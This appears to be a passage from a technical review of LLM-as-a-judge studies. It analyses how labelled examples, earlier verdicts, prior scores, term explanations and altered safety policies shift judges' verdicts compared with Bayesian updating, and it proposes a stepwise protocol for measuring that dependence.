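Shifting the judge's log odds by the same amount in either direction would also produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the log odds for the answers follow a bell curve centred slightly above zero, so that the judge accepts 55% of them. Shifting the curve up by one standard deviation raises acceptance to 87%, and shifting it down by the same amount lowers it to 19%. The downward shift changes more verdicts (36 points against 32) because more answers lie just above the cut-off than just below it. The observed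 pattern requires either that the answers are bunched just below the cut-off or that the two skews shift the log odds by different amounts. The judge's probabilities would show which is the case, but Ahmad and colleagues did not record them, and they present their explanation as an interpretation.

The contents of the examples could also explain the jumps. Both datasets used the same Yes-skewed set of four examples, so the second jump is not an independent replication. If the Yes examples in that set included vague answers, the judge would have learned to be lenient from them, as an ideal judge would. The set also had two questions about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had the reverse.

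Ahmad and colleagues argue that the question mix can't explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, because the judge's acceptance rates for different types of question differed by only about 9 points. But those rates are for the questions being graded, so they don't measure how much the type of question in an example affects the judge.

Runs with a single example give some further evidence that the labels affect verdicts. Acceptance was 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA when the example was labelled Yes rather than No. However, there were only two examples of each kind, and most of the MSVD-QA gap came from one No example, which gave an acceptance rate of 65.0%. The other No example gave 77.0%, and the two Yes examples gave 78.7% and 78.1%.

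With a single example, acceptance on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%, depending on which of the five examples was used. The system that wrote the answers saw the same examples, and they changed the format of its answers, so this 18-point spread can't be attributed to the judge alone. Only the results on the 200 fixed answers isolate the examples' effect on the judge.

Other models respond more evenly to label balance. *BiasICL* (2025) changed the share of positive examples shown to models that read medical images, and the models' positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with that share. Label balance therefore probably affects many models, but the evidence that only a Yes skew matters comes from four examples and one small model released in 2024.

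### Past cases with their decisions switched

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied newer models on a similar task in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. The models approved or denied refund and claim requests under a written policy, with three past cases in the prompt. The main experiment used 65 borderline requests and paraphrases of nine public policies. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved each request in one, two or three of four tries.

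In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game bought 9 days ago and played for 3 hours, because an update removed its co-op mode. The policy guarantees refunds within 14 days of purchase for games played for under 2 hours, and leaves other requests to the reviewer's discretion. The past cases were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. In one set of three, the customers had played for less than 2 hours, which justified approval. In the other set, the facts justified denial. For example, one customer had owned the game for 200 days and played it for 120 hours.

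The researchers showed each set of three cases with all of them marked APPROVE, all marked DENY, or no decisions. DeepSeek approved the co-op request every time when the second set was marked APPROVE, and in none of six tries when it was marked DENY.

DeepSeek's approval rates across all 65 requests were:

| Facts of the past cases | Marked DENY | No decision recorded | Marked APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
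| Call for approval | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Call for denial | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

Without any past cases, the rate was 55.1%.

Switching the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 41.7 percentage points on average. The increase was 32.7 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of invented policies, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason first reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points in a paired test. Part of that reduction may come from a lower starting point, because when DeepSeek saw no past cases, it approved 25% of requests with reasoning and 54% without it.

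The facts of the example cases moved verdicts in the opposite direction. When no decisions were recorded, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. For Luna, the difference was 21.0 points. Most of the difference came from the cases that deserved approval, which lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 22.3 points compared with a database search that returned nothing. The cases that deserved denial raised it by 6.7 points, which was within the range of chance.

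### Which of these shifts would a Bayesian make?

A Bayesian could reasonably learn from the recorded decisions how a company uses its discretion. Suppose a company is equally likely to be lenient, accepting a certain excuse 80% of the time, or strict, accepting it 20% of the time. Three near-copies marked APPROVE raise the chance that it will accept the next such request from 50% to 79%, and three marked DENY lower it to 21%, a difference of 58 points. Decisions on less similar cases should count for less. If a lenient company approves those cases 55% of the time and a strict one 45%, the difference between seeing three approvals and three denials is about 18 points.

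DeepSeek's response to the labels also depended on similarity. In a separate run, Yao and colleagues gave each request either its own near-copies or those of another request under the same policy. Switching the labels changed approval by 42.7 points with the request's own near-copies and by 9.0 with the other request's. This counts against the idea that the model only learns the base rate, because three approvals are equally good evidence of the overall approval rate whichever request they resemble. The two sets of cases also differed in which rules they involved, so similarity may not fully explain the gap.

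The response to individual labels looks less Bayesian. A Bayesian judge should learn much more about a company's strictness from the denial of a case that the rules plainly allow than from the denial of one that they plainly exclude. Yet compared with no recorded decisions, DENY labels lowered approval by 30.5 points when the facts called for denial and by 27.5 points when they called for approval. DeepSeek seems to have followed the labels regardless of how surprising they were, although the data don't rule out a large difference between the two effects.

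DENY labels also moved DeepSeek more than APPROVE labels did, as APPROVE labels raised approval by only 11 to 14 points. This reverses the pattern in Ahmad and colleagues' judge and is another reason to doubt that judges in general can be pushed only towards acceptance.

The effect of the example cases' facts is the hardest to reconcile with Bayes' rule. The judge approved more requests after seeing weak cases than after seeing strong ones. This gap was 29.5 points with APPROVE labels (the APPROVE column of the table), 26.1 without labels and 23.1 with DENY labels. A judge learning how strict a company is would show a gap with APPROVE labels, because approving weak cases suggests leniency. But it should show no gap when no decisions are recorded, so most of the gap must have another cause.

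The correctly labelled cases raise a related problem, because both kinds lowered the approval rate. It was 55.1% without past cases, 44.1% with approvable cases marked APPROVE, and 28.7% with deniable cases marked DENY. A Bayesian can't expect every possible piece of evidence to make it less favourable to a request, for the same reason that invented coin flips can't change a prediction on average. The results would clearly violate this rule if the model assigned probability only to these two kinds of evidence. It may also have assigned some to others, such as weak cases marked APPROVE, so the results are only suggestive.

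Yao and colleagues considered whether the facts might be correcting the model. The model could learn from approvable cases what a request lacks, such as a playing time under 2 hours, and so deny requests that deserve denial. In that case, approval should drop much less on requests that people would approve. Three annotators reached a clear answer on 39 of the requests. Approvable facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on the 19 that people would approve and by 23.3 points on the 20 that they would deny. With so few requests, the true difference between the groups could be more than 20 points in either direction. But the drop on requests that people would approve was clearly greater than zero, so correction can't be the only explanation.

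Two explanations remain. The model may notice what the request lacks and treat that lack as decisive when the rules don't. Or strong cases may make the request look worse by comparison, as an average essay does after three excellent ones. Only the first explanation involves an inference about the rules, which is mistaken but drawn from relevant evidence.

The experiment with another request's cases could have helped separate them, and there the push was still 22.3 points. But for 52 of the 65 requests, every borrowed approvable case relied on a rule that the request's own approvable cases also used, so the borrowed cases could also show what the request lacked. A better test would use approvable cases that reveal nothing missing from the request.

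The results above mostly concern borderline requests. Yao and colleagues also tested 72 other requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. Switching the labels changed approval by 4.0 points on these, compared with 11.5 points on the borderline ones. An ideal judge would show a similar difference, since its verdicts would change most on close calls. But both figures were measured using past cases from a different request, which have little effect anyway.

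Without past cases, Luna gave the same verdict six times out of six on 45 requests. Switching the labels on past cases that were near-copies of those requests still changed approval by 27.2 points, compared with 45.0 points on the other 20 requests. An evaluator can't assume that examples won't change a verdict just because the judge repeats it consistently without them.

### Do examples bring judges closer to people?

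When the criteria are familiar, labelled examples usually make judges agree only slightly more with people. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) gave three older models one human-graded example for each possible label, across 29 grading tasks. Average agreement with people rose by 0.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.14% for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4% for Llama 3 70B.

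The effect of examples varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When Claude 3 Sonnet rated the fluency of summaries, the examples raised its agreement with people from 4.5% to 35.6%. Its initial agreement was so low that it was probably using the scale differently from the annotators, and examples can show how the annotators used it.

Van den Burg and colleagues also used human labels outside the prompt. They used up to 100 labelled items per task to learn which human label each of the judge's labels usually corresponded to, then translated its verdicts accordingly. This raised agreement by 142% on average, partly because agreement started below 10% on some tasks. The translation used far more labels than the prompts did, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the gain suggests that much of the disagreement was about how to use the scale.

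In more recent results too, examples change a judge's strictness more than its accuracy. Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, had four models judge whether responses were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They compared a prompt without examples to one with two acceptable and two unacceptable responses. On about 3,400 responses, GPT-4o-mini's errors fell from 364 to 344 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 393 to 351, while Grok 4.1 Fast's rose from 382 to 393. Only Fanar, a Qatari model that had missed most violations, improved much. Its error rate fell from 14.9% to 12.4%.

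The judges also gave verdicts on 711 responses that experts considered partly acceptable, for which neither verdict is fully right. With the same four balanced examples, the share that GPT-4o-mini accepted rose from 38% to 41%, Gemini's from 45% to 47% and Grok's from 53% to 59%, while Fanar's, the highest, fell from 91% to 76%. Agreement between every pair of judges increased, as it should when Bayesians with different priors see the same evidence. But the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient stayed the same, so four examples were far from enough to eliminate the differences between them.

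In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, checked 600 answers to very hard questions against the correct answers. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and more detailed prompts hardly changed it. But the share of errors in which a model accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long prompt containing 14 examples.

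That drop amounts to only about six answers. At 96.5% accuracy a judge makes about 21 errors on 600 answers, so wrong acceptances fell from roughly 17 to 11. The long prompt also included stricter rules, such as rejecting an answer with one critical error in its reasoning, so the examples may not have caused the drop. Changing the level of detail in the prompt again affected hard cases most. It altered 2.5% of all verdicts, but 17.5% of verdicts on the 47 answers that the judges disagreed on most.

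Prompts with examples helped more when the judges rated how toxic a sentence was than when they rated its positive or negative sentiment, on which people agree more. For toxicity, the average distance from the human rating on a seven-point scale fell from 0.68 with the minimal prompt to 0.64 with three examples and short instructions, and to 0.50 with the long prompt. For sentiment, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.36.

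The largest gains come from examples that closely match the item being judged and carry information about a contested standard. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) gave judges varying amounts of human annotation for the same prompt and had them decide whether an AI agent's response leaked private information or left out something important. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the researchers' own careful labels rose from 0.45 to 0.59 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.47 for omissions. The test had only 30 items, but an improvement makes sense because people disagree about what counts as a leak, and a model can't work out the answer from general knowledge.

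Adding many more examples doesn't reliably help. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tried between zero and 15 random examples on five datasets, using a statistical test to check whether a judge's labels were good enough. In most cases, the result changed little after three to five examples. One exception was the SOMOS dataset, where two Gemini models kept improving up to 15 examples.

In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to 128 examples for grading answers to school mathematics problems. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed when it graded the same answers again. Its ratings became more consistent with more examples. But GPT-4o itself produced the example ratings and assessed whether its evaluations had improved. A judge's own ratings contain no new information about what people would accept, so they can make its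 verdicts more stable without making them more accurate.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports a similar effect. Each judge scored four responses to a question and was counted as correct if it gave the best response the highest score. Adding one reference response, scored by the model itself, raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. The gain was the same when the reference came from a different kind of question. It almost disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores per response, which gave 81.5% accuracy without a reference and 81.7% with the best type of reference. The reference therefore seems to have made the judge's scores more consistent rather than taught it anything about quality. Adding a sentence about what mattered for the type of question still raised accuracy by 2.1 points after averaging.

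Even when the examples carry real human labels, judges may not use all the information in them. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the grading guidelines and 16 human-labelled passages for each topic, and had it write short programs that grade search results. On four collections of search results, the programs agreed with human assessors more than Claude judges did with the same labelled passages in their prompts. But part of the gap may arise because the judges were smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and because the researchers had adjusted their method on three of the four collections.

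## What do earlier verdicts, new facts and changed rules do to a judge?

Labelled examples are not the only part of a prompt that can affect a judge's verdicts. If a judge grades many items in one conversation, its earlier verdicts stay in the prompt. If a writer resubmits a text, the prompt may still contain the old score. Evaluators also add explanations of unfamiliar terms, or rules that differ from the ones the model learned in training. Judges often respond to old verdicts and scores that carry little information, but often disregard changed rules, which state exactly what the evaluator wants.

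### Fifty verdicts in one conversation

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked 12 models, from the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, three yes-or-no questions: whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each question had 21 test items. The models judged each item ten times on its own and ten times after each of several prepared histories of 5 to 50 other items with their verdicts. The verdicts in a history were 90% No, 90% Yes or evenly split, and all were correct.

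The histories changed a model's most common verdict in 15.3% of cases. In Temkit's results, the models moved towards Yes whatever the history. Temkit nevertheless concludes that models drift towards the prevailing verdict, by about 5 percentage points on average, and that histories full of No verdicts have the larger effect.

The confusion comes from the bias score, which is

$$\text{score} = P(r \mid \text{history}) - P(r \mid \text{no history})$$

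Here $r$ is No after a mostly-No or balanced history, and Yes after a mostly-Yes history. So a negative score after a mostly-No history means fewer No verdicts, but Temkit interprets negative scores as a shift towards No.

| Earlier verdicts | Verdict counted | Average score | Change in the share of Yes verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% No | No | −0.11 | up 11 points |
| Half Yes, half No | No | −0.10 | up 10 points |
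| 90% Yes | Yes | +0.05 | up 5 points |

Two of the study's results confirm that the definition is right and the interpretation is wrong. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rejected five rude or inflammatory comments every time it saw them alone and accepted them every time after a mostly-No history. Each of these comments has a score of −1.00. On the code items, its average probability of Yes without a history was 0.13, so its probability of No could rise by at most 0.13. Yet its score on those items after a balanced history was −0.30, so the model must have moved towards Yes.

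The 5-point average combines scores that count different verdicts. Measured as a change in Yes verdicts, the average shift is about 9 points.

Temkit also reports that models moved towards the majority verdict in the history when it matched the item's correct verdict, and away from it otherwise. A general move towards Yes would produce the same pattern, because the study treats Yes as correct for two thirds of its items, including all the ambiguous ones.

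The standardised effect (the average score divided by its standard deviation) was roughly 0.35 on the most uncertain items and 0.15 on items that always got the same verdict without a history. People may not be able to guess which items the models are uncertain about. Without a history, the models gave the same verdict every time on about four in five of the items that Temkit had classed as ambiguous.

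### Five verdicts do as much as fifty

The size of the shift did not depend on the length of the history. Temkit argues that this rules out gradual Bayesian updating. That holds for a judge with a moderate prior. Suppose a judge starts with a Beta(5,5) prior on the share of No verdicts and treats the history as a random sample. If 90% of the verdicts are No, the expected share of No rises from 0.50 to 0.63 after 5 verdicts and to 0.83 after 50.

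A judge with a weaker prior would level off sooner. With Beta(0.5,0.5), the expected share is 0.83 after 5 verdicts and 0.89 after 50. But that judge's probability of No on an evenly balanced item would rise by 33 percentage points after 5 verdicts, whereas the models in the study gave fewer No verdicts.

This explanation fails whatever the prior, because a judge that is learning the base rate should answer Yes more often after a mostly-Yes history than after a mostly-No history of the same length. These models' Yes rate instead rose more after mostly-No histories (11 points) than after mostly-Yes ones (5 points).

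Another experiment placed five mostly-No verdicts at the start or end of a 50-verdict history, or spread them through it, and made the other 45 balanced. The scores for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 on code were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, respectively. After a fully balanced history of 50 verdicts, the two models scored −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items, an average of about −0.38. Temkit concludes that five biased verdicts are enough to affect the scores, wherever they appear, but a simpler explanation is that they had almost no effect.

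So the models seem to have responded mainly to the presence of graded items, not to the balance of verdicts. A long prompt alone had less effect. When Temkit replaced the graded items with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, the scores shrank to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano, within the range of chance, and −0.18 for Llama.

The mostly-No histories consisted mainly of terrible items, such as code with glaring security holes. A mediocre item may look better after them, which could explain why Yes verdicts rose most after these histories. Yao and colleagues' approval judges similarly approved more requests after seeing weak past cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Chen and colleagues that language models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones.

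This kind of contrast is not necessarily an error. Suppose a judge assumes that 20% of rejected code has patchy error handling. After a history in which all the rejected code has far worse flaws, it might lower that estimate to 10%. If its estimate for accepted code stays the same, the odds of Yes double for code with patchy error handling. An ideal judge could therefore become more lenient after many rejections, if what it learned about the criteria outweighed what it learned about the base rate.

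Temkit's experiment can't show whether the models reasoned this way, because the verdicts in the histories always matched the items. Testing this would require changing the verdicts while keeping the items the same, as Yao and colleagues did with past cases.

### Are earlier verdicts evidence at all?

Earlier verdicts are evidence of the marking standard if a person gave them, but not if the judge did, because the judge derived its verdicts from the items and its existing estimate of the standard. The judge's own verdicts are like coin flips that a predictor generates itself, which should not change its prediction on average (the martingale property).

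The earlier items can still be informative. If 45 of the 50 submissions so far were poor, the next one from the same source is probably poor too. But a judge that learns this from the items should not count its own verdicts on them as additional evidence.

Temkit's histories fall between the two cases. Temkit prepared the verdicts, which were correct, but they appeared in the conversation as the judge's own replies. The judge could reasonably have learned something about the standard from them if it suspected that someone else had written them, but it should have learned nothing if it took them for its own.

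Temkit also had three models grade all 21 items in one conversation, so that the history consisted of their real verdicts. When the good items came first, then the ambiguous ones and then the bad ones, the share of No verdicts rose from 7% early on to 100% by the fourteenth position. This rise is weak evidence that earlier verdicts influenced later ones, because the clearly bad items began at about that point and a judge with no memory would show much the same rise. Temkit acknowledges this in an appendix.

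### An earlier score for the same item

An earlier score for the same item is more obviously relevant than verdicts on other items. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a score moves the new score towards it in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, after experiments in which people's estimates moved towards a number they had just seen, even when they knew it came from spinning a wheel.

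Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. The texts included summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. In one version of the prompt, the judge saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. A second version added that the text was a revision. A third also gave the attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. The judge was not told that the score was random. All the prior scores were failing ones because, in the intended workflow, a text that passes does not come back for revision.

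All eight judges gave a lower average mark when the prompt included the earlier score than they did with the plain prompt. The drop ranged from 0.009 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which was within the range of chance, to 0.706 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.411. Acceptance fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

A small change in score can change many verdicts if enough texts lie near the pass mark. Gemma 2 9B's scores fell by only 0.07 points, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's scores fell more, by 0.27 points, but its acceptance rate fell less, by 4.4 percentage points.

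An ideal judge might also lower its score, since nothing in the prompt showed that the earlier score was random. If $r$ is the score the judge would give on its own and $a$ is the earlier score, a simple Bayesian compromise is

$$s = (1-w)\,r + w\,a$$

The weight $w$ depends on the reliability the judge assigns to the earlier score relative to its own reading. If so, the new score should fall by $w$ times the gap between $r$ and $a$, and raising the earlier score by one point should raise the new score by $w$.

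We can check both predictions against the published figures for GPT-4.1 on one summary. Its average score was 4.245 with the plain prompt and 3.817 across prompts with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, which average 2.475. The drop of 0.43 is 24% of the gap between 4.245 and 2.475, so $w$ is 0.24. The new score rose by 0.27 for each point of the earlier score, close to the same weight. On this summary, the judge behaved much as if it were averaging its own score with the earlier one and giving the earlier one about a third as much weight as its own.

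Kapetanovic and colleagues emphasise a different pattern, suggesting that the presence of an earlier score matters more than its value. On one story, GPT-4.1 almost always gave a score beginning with 5 under the plain prompt, and always gave one beginning with 4 when any earlier score was present. The probabilities of these digits hardly changed with the value of the earlier score.

But the first digit is too crude to establish this. The average score for the story fell from 5.00 to 4.36, so the judge was giving fractional scores. A judge that weighted the earlier score at about a quarter would have given scores from about 4.0 to 4.7 as the earlier score rose from 1.0 to 3.9, and nearly all of these begin with 4.

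There is better evidence that the value of the earlier score is not the whole explanation. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score and other details about the revision, its scores for the summary no longer depended on that value, but they were still 0.46 points lower than when the prompt included no earlier score. GPT-4.1 may have inferred from the rest of the prompt that the text had failed before. The prompt also gave an attempt number, so the drop can't be attributed to the earlier score alone.

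A second experiment used messages from a marketing system that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older classifier had labelled 441 of these messages and was right about half the time. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's mistakes when it did not see the old label, and 11.3% when it did. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for the messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

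This shows that wrong labels can do harm, but they would sometimes mislead even an ideal judge. Suppose the judge knew that the classifier was right half the time and that its mistakes were split evenly between the other two categories. The classifier would then be twice as likely to give a particular label when that label was correct as when either of the others was (0.50 against 0.25), so the judge should double the odds of the label it saw against each alternative. It would abandon the right label for the wrong one it was shown if it had previously thought the right label more probable, but less than twice as probable. Every old label in the experiment was wrong, so following the labels could only lower accuracy. An evaluator would also need to know how often correct labels help.

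Even if a judge gives the earlier score the right weight, its score may not be what the evaluator wants, because a second opinion is useful mainly when it is independent. If the evaluator later averages the two scores, the first one counts twice.

### Explaining unfamiliar terms

Judges can also change their verdicts too little. Alloula and colleagues tested this with 13 models, three of them built for safety checks, that labelled user requests as safe or unsafe. One set of 194 English requests used slang or referred to events after July 2024, which most of the models were unlikely to know. The researchers gave the judges a short explanation of the unfamiliar term and left the safety policy unchanged.

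The explanations raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed unsafe requests against false alarms. The gain was 0.09 for GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. The explanations did not consistently help on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because the models could already interpret most of the regional terms.

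On the non-English requests, the judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts when they received an explanation. Alloula and colleagues take this as a sign of strong priors, but a judge should keep its verdict if it had already guessed the meaning or if the request is safe under either meaning. The 70% figure would be informative only if compared with the share of verdicts that an ideal judge would keep.

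The rate also includes changes unrelated to learning. Judges that changed more verdicts after a relevant explanation also tended to change more after an irrelevant one taken from another request, so some judges may just be less stable.

To test whether weaker priors lead to larger updates, the researchers looked up how common each request's rarest word was in a large sample of web text. Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words, as the Bayesian account predicts. But word frequency is only a rough proxy for the strength of a judge's prior, because it is the same for every judge even though their training data differed. Requests with rare words may also be harder to classify, which would make verdicts less stable regardless of what was added to the prompt.

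The problem is clearest when common words are given new meanings. Telling the judges that "LeBron" was sexual slang changed the verdict on one request in 38% of cases, although the basketball player's name is very common online. Telling them that "learn Chinese" was an insult aimed at struggling athletes changed no verdicts. Alloula and colleagues suggest that this new meaning was closer to the phrase's usual one, so the judges detected no conflict. But the request in that case was a question about whether everyone would soon be speaking Chinese, which seems harmless under either meaning, so there was probably no reason to change the verdict.

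The judge's probability of "unsafe" before it sees the explanation would be a better measure of the prior. Alloula and colleagues recorded only the verdicts, but they suggest asking each judge beforehand about its knowledge of the topic.

### Changing the rules

The same judges also received altered safety policies. The standard policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It allowed neutral information about most of these topics and treated more serious content as unsafe. One altered policy made all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of the five topics unsafe, so even a request for self-harm support resources would count as unsafe.

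On the non-English requests, the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts under the altered policies, when they should have changed more than 15%. They did about equally well with the standard policy and with no policy. An evaluator who tests a judge only with a standard policy therefore can't tell whether its verdicts come from the policy or from its training.

When the researchers then stopped mentioning safety and asked the judges to sort requests into classes 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The researchers conclude that the words "safe" and "unsafe" trigger strong priors from safety training, while "1" and "2" do not.

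More changes did not always mean better verdicts. The researchers compared balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on the two classes. Guessing gives 50%. Across the two altered policies and five sets of material, using classes 1 and 2 raised balanced accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, with the largest gain from 57.5% to 68.1%. But it fell from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges assessed models' replies to the non-English requests under the stricter policy.

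Besides changing the names, the new prompt stated the rules more directly, which may explain some of the improvement. The original altered policies worked indirectly, for instance by stating that sexual content was always "high severity", which made it unsafe under another line of the prompt. The class 1 and 2 prompt listed which content belonged in each class, topic by topic.

Alloula and colleagues point out that the two prompts gave similar results under the standard policy, which suggests that the judges understood both. But the judges did just as well under that policy with no rules, so the comparison doesn't show that the two sets of rules were equally clear. A fairer test would use the topic-by-topic layout with the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

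### Strong priors, or something else?

The researchers' own control experiment is hard to reconcile with the judges having a strong prior about what is unsafe. They told the judges that any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and that content unrelated to sport was always safe. Most judges obeyed, even when this meant labelling harmful requests as safe. The exceptions included the Claude models, Tiny Aya (a small model from Cohere) and Nemotron (a safety model from Nvidia), which mislabelled more than 15% of these requests under the new rule.

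A judge should start out more confident that a violent threat is unsafe than that a neutral question about sex is safe. Suppose its prior odds are 999 to 1 that the threat is unsafe and 9 to 1 that the question is safe. If one sentence about ball sports can overturn the first prior, an explicit rule about sexual content should easily overturn the second. But most judges changed their verdict on the threat and not on the question.

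A prior about what the evaluator means may fit better than one about which requests are unsafe. A judge with this prior would conclude from a strange rule about ball sports that the evaluator is setting an artificial task, and would assume that a policy that looks mostly standard is probably a standard policy. But a careful Bayesian could not keep believing the policy was standard after reading the altered lines, since a standard policy would not state that all self-harm content is safe.

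Developers may also have trained some judges to resist altered instructions, a possibility Alloula and colleagues raise for the specialised safety models. Users who want harmful answers often try to redefine what counts as harmful, so developers have good reason to train models to ignore such attempts. This could explain why Claude and Nemotron kept calling harmful requests unsafe under the ball-sports rule.

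Training to ignore loosened rules explains the other results less well. A model trained this way should still adapt to stricter rules, but the judges adapted about as badly to the stricter policy (54.1% balanced accuracy on the non-English requests) as to the mixed one (57.5%). Developers also train models not to refuse harmless requests, which might make the models less likely to label a neutral question unsafe.

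The judges may also have missed details in the rules. The prompts told them to answer without explanation, and Filbry and colleagues found that models use stated evidence much better when they reason first. The ball-sports policy was only three lines long, while the changes in each altered safety policy were easy to miss in a longer text that looked familiar.

Judges can also be too sensitive to a policy's wording, which a rigid prior would not predict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek judge assessing an AI agent that had republished copyrighted health information. The judge labelled this safe in all three runs under the original policy, but unsafe under a reworded policy with the same meaning, citing a rule against sharing confidential information without permission. This is one case, and safety training probably doesn't leave a strong prior about copyright.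 In a check by Alloula and colleagues, three rewordings of the prompt barely changed most judges' accuracy, although individual verdicts can change while accuracy stays the same.

Adding evidence gradually would help an evaluator tell a strong prior from resistance. The evaluator could state the altered rule, add graded examples that follow it a few at a time, and record the judge's probability of "unsafe" on new items. If the judge has a strong prior but updates as a Bayesian would, the log odds should move steadily with each independent example until the verdict changes. If training has taught it to disregard such rules, the log odds should barely move. If it overlooked the changed lines, one or two examples that draw attention to them should be enough to change the verdict.

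## How can an evaluator measure and reduce the dependence on examples?

An evaluator can find out what a judge's verdicts depend on by grading the same items repeatedly and changing one part of the prompt at a time. The first step is to rerun the unchanged prompt to see how many verdicts change anyway. If 8% do, then a 9% change after shuffling the examples is weak evidence that their order affects the verdicts.

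| Step | What the evaluator changes | What this isolates | What a Bayesian judge could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat | Nothing | Random variation in the judge's replies | Vary its verdicts if it samples them, but keep the same probabilities |
| 2. Reorder | The order of the examples | Sensitivity to order | Change nothing, unless the order has a meaning |
| 3. Redraw | The examples, keeping the label balance | Sensitivity to the examples' contents | Change some verdicts, if the new examples point to a different standard |
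| 4. Rebalance | The share of Yes labels | Sensitivity to label balance | Change verdicts on close items, if it takes the examples for a random sample |
| 5. Switch | The labels, keeping the examples' facts | Sensitivity to labels apart from contents | Follow the labels, most of all on items like the examples |
| 6. Compare | Nothing, but people label the items too | Whether the changes are improvements | Still be wrong, if its prior is bad |

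### Repeating the identical prompt

The best template for the first step is a study of reworded instructions, whose baseline also works for examples. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items from four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, which of two passages is more relevant, which of two responses is better, and how coherent a summary is on a scale from 1 to 5. They ran each judge on each item twice with one wording of the instruction and twice with another. The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement across the two wordings minus the baseline, which is its agreement with itself on the identical prompt.

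Rewording lowered judges' agreement by 18.1 percentage points on coherence, the task with a five-point scale, compared with 5.7 on factual statements, 4.5 on preferences and 3.4 on relevance. A five-point scale has more boundaries for a small shift to cross. When the researchers merged the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the drop on coherence shrank to 7.4 points.

These averages leave out cases where a judge repeated its verdict on the same wording less than 90% of the time, because a noisy judge can look stable. On coherence, Llama 3 8B's verdicts always matched on the same wording but matched only 66.8% of the time across wordings, a loss of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdicts matched 67.0% of the time on the same wording and 61.6% of the time across wordings, a loss of 5.4 points. The smaller loss makes DeepSeek look more stable, although its verdicts matched across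 wordings less often than Llama's.

A little algebra shows why. If a judge says Yes to an item with probability $p$ under one prompt and $q$ under another, and each reply is an independent draw, the expected change in agreement is

$$\underbrace{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}_{\text{across prompts}} \;-\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2\big]}_{\text{with itself}} \;=\; -(p-q)^2$$

If a judge samples its verdicts, a new set of examples that moves an item's probability of Yes from 40% to 60% lowers agreement by only 4 points, from 52% to 48%. A judge that always returns its more probable verdict flips from No to Yes when the probability moves from 49% to 51%, so agreement on that item falls from 100% to zero. An evaluator should record the judge's probabilities or, where the provider hides them, the share of Yes verdicts over several calls.

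Rewording a prompt sometimes has no measurable effect beyond the noise floor. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) used a judge to mark answers to medical questions, and found that rewording the marking rubric changed no more labels than running the same rubric again.

Small samples can also hide a real effect. Suppose rerunning the same prompt changes 6% of verdicts and shuffling the examples changes 9%. On 200 items, that is 12 changes against 18, a gap that chance could easily produce. On 1,000 items, it is 60 against 90, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

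### Reordering and redrawing the examples

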